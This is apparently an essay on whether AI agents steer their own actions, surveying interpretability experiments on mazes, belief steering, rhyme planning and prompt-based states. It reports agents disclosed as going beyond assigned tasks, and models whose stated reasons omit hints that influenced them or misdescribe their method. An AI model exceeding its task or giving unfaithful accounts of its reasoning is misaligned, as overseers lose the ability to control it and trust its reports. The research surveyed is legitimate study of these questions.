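Success at long tasks is still good evidence of flexible control, because errors accumulate. Suppose each step has a 1 per cent chance of a mistake that ruins the task unless the system corrects it. Without correction, the system would complete 37 per cent of 100-step tasks (0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37) and less than 1 per cent of 500-step tasks. A system that completes half of its 500-step tasks must therefore either make very few serious mistakes or correct many of them. Long tasks also tend to bring surprises, such as a missing file or a failed command, that a fixed sequence of steps could not handle.

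However, the corrections might all serve an outcome that is no longer worth anything, as when the offer ended and the bookshop's repair became pointless. METR's measure records whether a system finishes a task, so it can't show whether the system would stop if the task became pointless.

A completed task doesn't show whether the corrections came from the network, from software that rejects bad edits, from a second model that checks the work, or from a person who steps in. Similarly, if a boy moved a spider's legs with strings, getting it across a whole field would only be more evidence of the boy's skill.

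In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that some of their agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks. This is evidence that the people who set a task don't control every step towards it, but it doesn't show that the agents had goals of their own, because they may only have pursued the assigned task too far. To find out which part of a system is responsible for its corrections, an investigator has to change one part and keep the others the same, as the ARC Prize Foundation did when it ran Astra with two kinds of software.

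## Do a model's internal states steer what it does?

Investigators can also change one part of a network's activity and leave everything else alone. This is useful because different internal processes can produce the same behaviour. When the repair agent edits the discount function, the network may represent the fact that customers are paying too much, or it may only be continuing a familiar pattern of errors and edits. Even a varied series of devaluation tests may not distinguish between the two.

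### Reading a state and changing it

Suppose a language model is moving through a maze towards a goal square, and a probe trained on the model's internal activity correctly indicates that the goal is to the left. The activity contains information about where the goal is, but the model may not use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, although the task needs no planning. A powerful probe might also do some of the computation itself. If it can read where the walls are from the model's activity, it could calculate a route that the model never calculated.

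Suppose the researchers erase the activity that the probe was reading, and the model starts to wander. The network must have been using that activity for something, but not necessarily as a record of where the goal is. Similarly, drinking too much can stop someone from finding her way home without erasing her knowledge of the route.

A more informative test is to change the activity so that it represents the goal as being on the right. If the model then turns right, the rest of the network probably does use the activity to locate the goal. To show that a state controls an action, then, researchers have to alter the state and see the action change in the way the state's supposed content predicts. The alteration should also be realistic. In Davidson's example, a climber's desire and belief loosen his grip, but only by unnerving him. Similarly, activity much stronger than normal may change a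 network's output without showing how the network usually works.

### Wrong turns and inaccurate maps

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues looked for such states in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights. The model received a whole maze as text, with symbols for the walls, the open squares, the goal and its own position. It reasoned briefly, moved one square, and received the updated maze. The researchers had first tried hiding parts of the maze until the model came near them, but the model kept retracing its steps and rarely reasoned about its earlier moves. Even the more advanced GPT-5.1 walked towards known dead ends in these partly hidden mazes.

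With the whole maze visible, about 97 per cent of the model's moves on grids 7 squares wide were on a shortest route, compared with 79 per cent on grids 15 squares wide. The researchers then mirrored the grids, rotated them, flipped them along the diagonal, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference, and they conclude that the model responded to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. But the test could miss a habit such as going right. If the original grids had no overall direction, that habit would help on some grids and hurt on others, and the effect would cancel out in the average.

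The agent did respond to a key it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. With the door gone, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. When two routes were equally short and the key lay on one of them, it collected the key 67 per cent of the time. This looks like reactive behaviour, since the key attracted the agent even when it was useless. However, the instructions explained at length how keys open doors, which may have suggested that the key mattered, and when the two routes were equally short, going past the key did not lengthen the route.

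To find out what the network represented, the researchers recorded its activity just before it began to reason. They trained a probe to predict, from this activity and a square's coordinates, whether the square contained a wall, open space, the agent or the goal. They then applied the probe to every square to produce a map, and it labelled about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It usually put the agent and the goal in roughly the right place, but it spread them over neighbouring squares and did worse on walls. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted signals, labelled 39 per cent correctly.

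Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't use its guess about one move to work out the next. From the activity before reasoning, it got the first move right 40 per cent of the time and all of the first four moves right 13 per cent of the time. From the activity after reasoning, the figures were 54 and 9 per cent. Reasoning seems to make the next move clearer while information about later moves fades. Random guessing would give 25 and 0.4 per cent, but anyone who knows that paths often run straight could do better than that.

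The decoded maps could also explain some of the agent's mistakes. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the decoded map. The share fell from 88 per cent on grids with few walls to 37 per cent in the densest mazes. Some of these matches must be luck, because there are only four possible moves and a wrong move may happen to suit an inaccurate map. At every grid size, the agent's moves also fitted the real maze slightly better than the decoded map, whereas the opposite would be expected if the agent was steering by that map. Arghal and colleagues suggest that this happened because they lost information when they reduced each blurred position to a single square.

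In a smaller experiment, the researchers altered the network's states instead of only reading them. They moved the agent or the goal so that the best move changed, recorded the network's activity on the new maze, and copied it into a run on the old one. A network processes its input in a series of layers. Copying the activity of a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, but copying all the layers at once always did. The information that selects the move is therefore probably spread over many layers. But replacing the activity in every layer is nearly the same as showing the network the other maze, so it reveals little about the map. The researchers did not test whether the agent would follow a change to the decoded map itself, such as moving only the goal on it.

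### Beliefs about Paris and New York

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues altered the internal states they had read. They were testing for HOT-3, one of the indicators of consciousness that Butlin, Robert Long and others proposed in 2023. It comes from higher-order theories, which hold roughly that a mental state is conscious if the system represents itself as being in that state. To meet HOT-3, a system must form beliefs, choose actions based on them, and tend to revise them when it monitors its own states.

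In a typical trial, a user says that the capital of France is New York and then asks what the capital is. The model writes out its reasoning and then answers. The researchers count the answer as the action, and the network's representations of Paris and New York as competing beliefs. To measure these beliefs, they copy the activity from one layer at one step into a separate run of the same model, where it replaces the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model goes on to mention Paris, they count that piece of activity as representing Paris. If 60 of 100 pieces represent Paris and 20 represent New York, Paris leads by 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40.

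They tested two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, on factual questions like this one and on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. For the factual questions, the true answer's median lead was:

| What the prompt added to the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| **A neutral mention of the false answer** | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| **A claim that the false answer was true** | −0.35 | 0.21 |
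| **The same claim, from an anonymous Reddit post** | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| **The same claim, from an encyclopedia** | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| **The claim, and an instruction to trust its own knowledge** | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| **The claim, and an instruction to trust the user** | −0.49 | 0.12 |

The false answer gained more from an encyclopedia than from a Reddit post, as expected if the measure tracks something like belief. The model also tended to give the answer that dominated the reasoning.

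The researchers then took activity that carried the losing answer and added it at every tenth step of the reasoning, stopping before the final answer. They counted a trial as a success if the gap between the model's scores for the two answers moved in the intended direction. This happened in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of trials, depending on the model, the task and the answer they were strengthening, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. A model whose preference for Paris fell from 4 points to 3 would count as a success even if it still answered "Paris", so these figures don't measure how often the added activity changed the model's answer.

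The evidence also doesn't establish that these states are beliefs. Activity that represents New York might be part of the thought that New York is the capital of France, or of the thought that the user is wrong about New York. Averaging over the whole answer reduces this problem, and a neutral mention of the false answer changed the measure much less than a claim did. A stricter experiment would strengthen the activity that represents New York and then ask the model which river runs through the capital of France. If the model had come to believe the claim, it should answer the Hudson.

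To test self-monitoring, the researchers adapted neurofeedback, in which people learn to control their brain activity by watching a signal of it. They showed each model 30 questions, labelled from 1 to 3 according to how strongly one of the answers had figured in its earlier reasoning. The model then had to label new questions without being told what the labels meant. Random guessing would get 33 per cent right. Gemma got 42 to 48 per cent right on factual questions and 39 to 43 per cent on pronouns. Llama got 46 to 54 per cent right on factual questions but did no better than chance on pronouns.

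A model might do this by noticing something in the wording of the questions. To check, the researchers left the text unchanged and added internal activity that represented the false answer. On factual questions, Gemma then gave that answer the highest label in 47 per cent of cases, up from 17 per cent, so its labels depended partly on its internal state. But HOT-3 also requires a system to revise its beliefs because of what it finds when it monitors itself, and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept that it remains unclear how models might do this. They don't claim that the models are conscious, and whether agency requires consciousness is a separate question.

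### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a state with a much more specific effect. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Since the model produces one token at a time, it might have chosen the rhyme only when it reached the last word. To find out, the researchers built a substitute for part of the network out of 30 million "features", units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a particular word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

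According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the line ended in "habit" when the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit", and in "jaguar" when they suppressed the feature for rhymes with "it". In 25 other poems, they added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the planning stage, and the model ended its line with that word in 70 per cent of cases. The rest of the line often changed to suit the new ending. When they tried the same kind of change at each position in the carrot poem, it worked only at the line break.

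This is good evidence that a state selected the last word in advance and shaped the words leading up to it. It is less clear how common such planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. They also say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose successful cases to report.

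Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in the Qwen-3 family of open models. They count a model as planning only if an internal state causes it to produce a certain word later and to write something beforehand that makes room for that word. For example, to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a", while the model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) usually got "an" right. When the researchers switched off the features for the coming word, models got "an" right less often. When they made those features five times as strong in cases where a model had failed, it did better.

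On couplets, however, the Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme ahead of time but rarely built the line towards it. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a more positive example, in which steering Gemma 2 9B towards rhymes with "light" can change earlier words in the line as well as the last one. It also proposes a way to measure whether a line leads up to its ending. The experimenter removes the couplet's first line and the last word of the second, then has the model complete what is left. If the model wrote the second line to end in "trick", it should produce "trick" more often than it does after other lines.

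Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried the rhyme experiment on four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters and got the most sceptical results. Adding a rhyme word's feature at the line break made the model begin its line with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but didn't change the rhyme six words later. Altering a plan for the end of the line would have changed that rhyme. Jacopin also replaced all the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

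Jacopin does not think this refutes the Anthropic result. The models were far smaller than Claude, and his method favours features that directly produce a word over those that might represent a plan for one. His negative result also fits Hanna and Ameisen's finding that planning increases with model size. Still, language models that rhyme may not all choose their rhymes in advance.

### When the state is a note

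A language agent also keeps information outside the network, in its thread and its files. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) tests whether such information controls what an agent does. Its "states" are parts of the prompt, such as a reason, a memory or a constraint, rather than activity inside the network.

On each trial the model had six possible actions. It could choose option A or option B, veto the proposal, defer, recall an earlier commitment, or mark its output as invalid. Jia fixed the correct action for each version of the prompt before the model ran, and kept it hidden from the model. Some changes to the prompt, such as a new constraint, altered which action was correct, and others were irrelevant. The score for each kind of information was:

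score = *P*(correct action | relevant change) − *P*(changed action | irrelevant change)

An agent that reacts to every change can score at most 1 − 1 = 0, and one that never reacts scores 0 − 0 = 0. The measure therefore gives low scores both to an agent that changes a total whenever a customer insists and to one that ignores a new price list.

The models' accuracy depended on whether the prompt contained the decisive information for each case. When Jia removed only that information, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell from 99.8 to 3.7 per cent. Neither making outputs more varied nor matching how often each action usually occurred made up for the loss. Two newer models, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3 Max, achieved perfect accuracy with the decisive information alone, but that information included the code for the correct action, so they had little to do but follow it.

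The models sometimes followed the information they were given too readily. When Jia inserted the decisive information from a different case, GPT-5.4 mini acted on it 96 per cent of the time and Qwen3 Max 53 per cent. A state can therefore control an action even when nothing in the system checks whether it is the right state to act on. A simple software check that made the agent defer when the information belonged to another case reduced the rate to 3 per cent.

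Jia also used the score to predict whether six models would succeed on 300 real bug reports. The models had to find the file that needed changing, but not fix it. A model succeeded if that file was among its first three guesses and it broke none of the constraints. Predictions based on other facts, such as the model's identity and confidence, ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 87.3 per cent of the time. Adding the score raised this to 93.5 per cent.

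Jia denies that these results reveal any mechanism inside the network or show that the models are agents. The results still matter for the bookshop repair, because the best candidate for the agent there was the network running on one thread. A note in that thread may be one of the agent's own states even though it is outside the network. If the owner edits a note to name a different file as the one containing the discount function, and the agent then opens that file, the note is steering the agent in the way its content predicts.

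### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

The reasons an agent writes down for its actions may have had nothing to do with what it did. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, it answered 95. When asked how, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. In fact, one group of features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. A model's explanation may not match its method because, as the researchers point out, it learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do arithmetic by whatever method training happens to produce.

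Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can affect the answer. To test whether models disclose what influenced them, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user favours a certain answer, and check whether a model that uses the hint acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that earlier work found reasoning models can leave such influences out of their thinking. The new study compared the thinking with the final answer that a user reads. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93 per cent of its thinking and in none of its answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 97.8 per cent of its thinking and 5.3 per cent of its answers.

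These percentages depend on which judge decides whether a model has acknowledged a hint. In *Lie to Me*, one automatic judge rated 69.7 per cent of the reasoning as faithful and another rated 82.6 per cent. They disagreed most about hints that invited the model to please the user, so the finding that models acknowledge social pressure less often than hints that involve breaking rules may be less reliable than the study's other results. Mentioning a hint also doesn't prove that it affected the answer, since a model may discuss a hint and then ignore it.

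People misreport their reasons too. Psychologists call this confabulation when the person doesn't know the explanation is false. In an experiment from the 1970s, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and almost all of them denied that its position could have mattered. But they still had some control over their choice, since they had examined the stockings and could have put a torn pair back. Claude's false account of how it does addition likewise doesn't prove that it has no control over what it does.

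The comparison is imperfect because a shopper who confabulates believes what she says, while it is unclear whether anything in a language model believes the explanation it writes. A model's explanations are also easier to check. Researchers can run the same model again without the hint, or edit a sentence of its reasoning and see what follows. Suppose the repair agent writes that refunds share a function with orders, so it will create a separate function for the discount. The owner could replace that sentence with "Refunds have their own function." If the agent still creates the separate function, and hasn't learned from the files that refunds and orders share one, the original sentence probably didn't cause its choice.

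### From one state to the whole system

Even a state that has been shown to control an action may belong only to a component rather than to the system as a whole, like the signal that widens a person's pupils. The feature for "rabbit" controls how a line of verse ends, but the experiment doesn't show that the choice of rhyme depended on any wider aim.

A connection in both directions seems to be missing. The state should depend on the whole system's goal and on what the system has found out, and it should affect many of the system's activities in a way that serves that goal. Buehler's executive system plays this role in humans. A planner's prediction of an outcome could play it in a machine, provided that the prediction changes when the world does.

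Researchers could look for such a connection in the repair agent. Suppose they find activity that seems to represent the shop's discount offer as still running, and they alter it to represent the offer as over. If only the wording of the agent's next code comment changes, the state has a local effect. If the agent stops editing the function, cancels the test it was about to run, corrects its notes and tells the owner that the repair is no longer needed, the state affects much more of what the system does.

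They would also have to check that the state responds to evidence. In a fresh run, they could put a notice in the shop's files saying that the offer has ended, and see whether the activity changes by itself once the agent reads it. Then they could hold the activity at its old value while the agent reads the same notice. If the agent carries on with the repair, its normal response to the notice depends on that state. If it stops anyway, something else is causing it to stop, perhaps a second copy of the information elsewhere in the network or a rule in the surrounding software that ends the loop whenever an offer expires.
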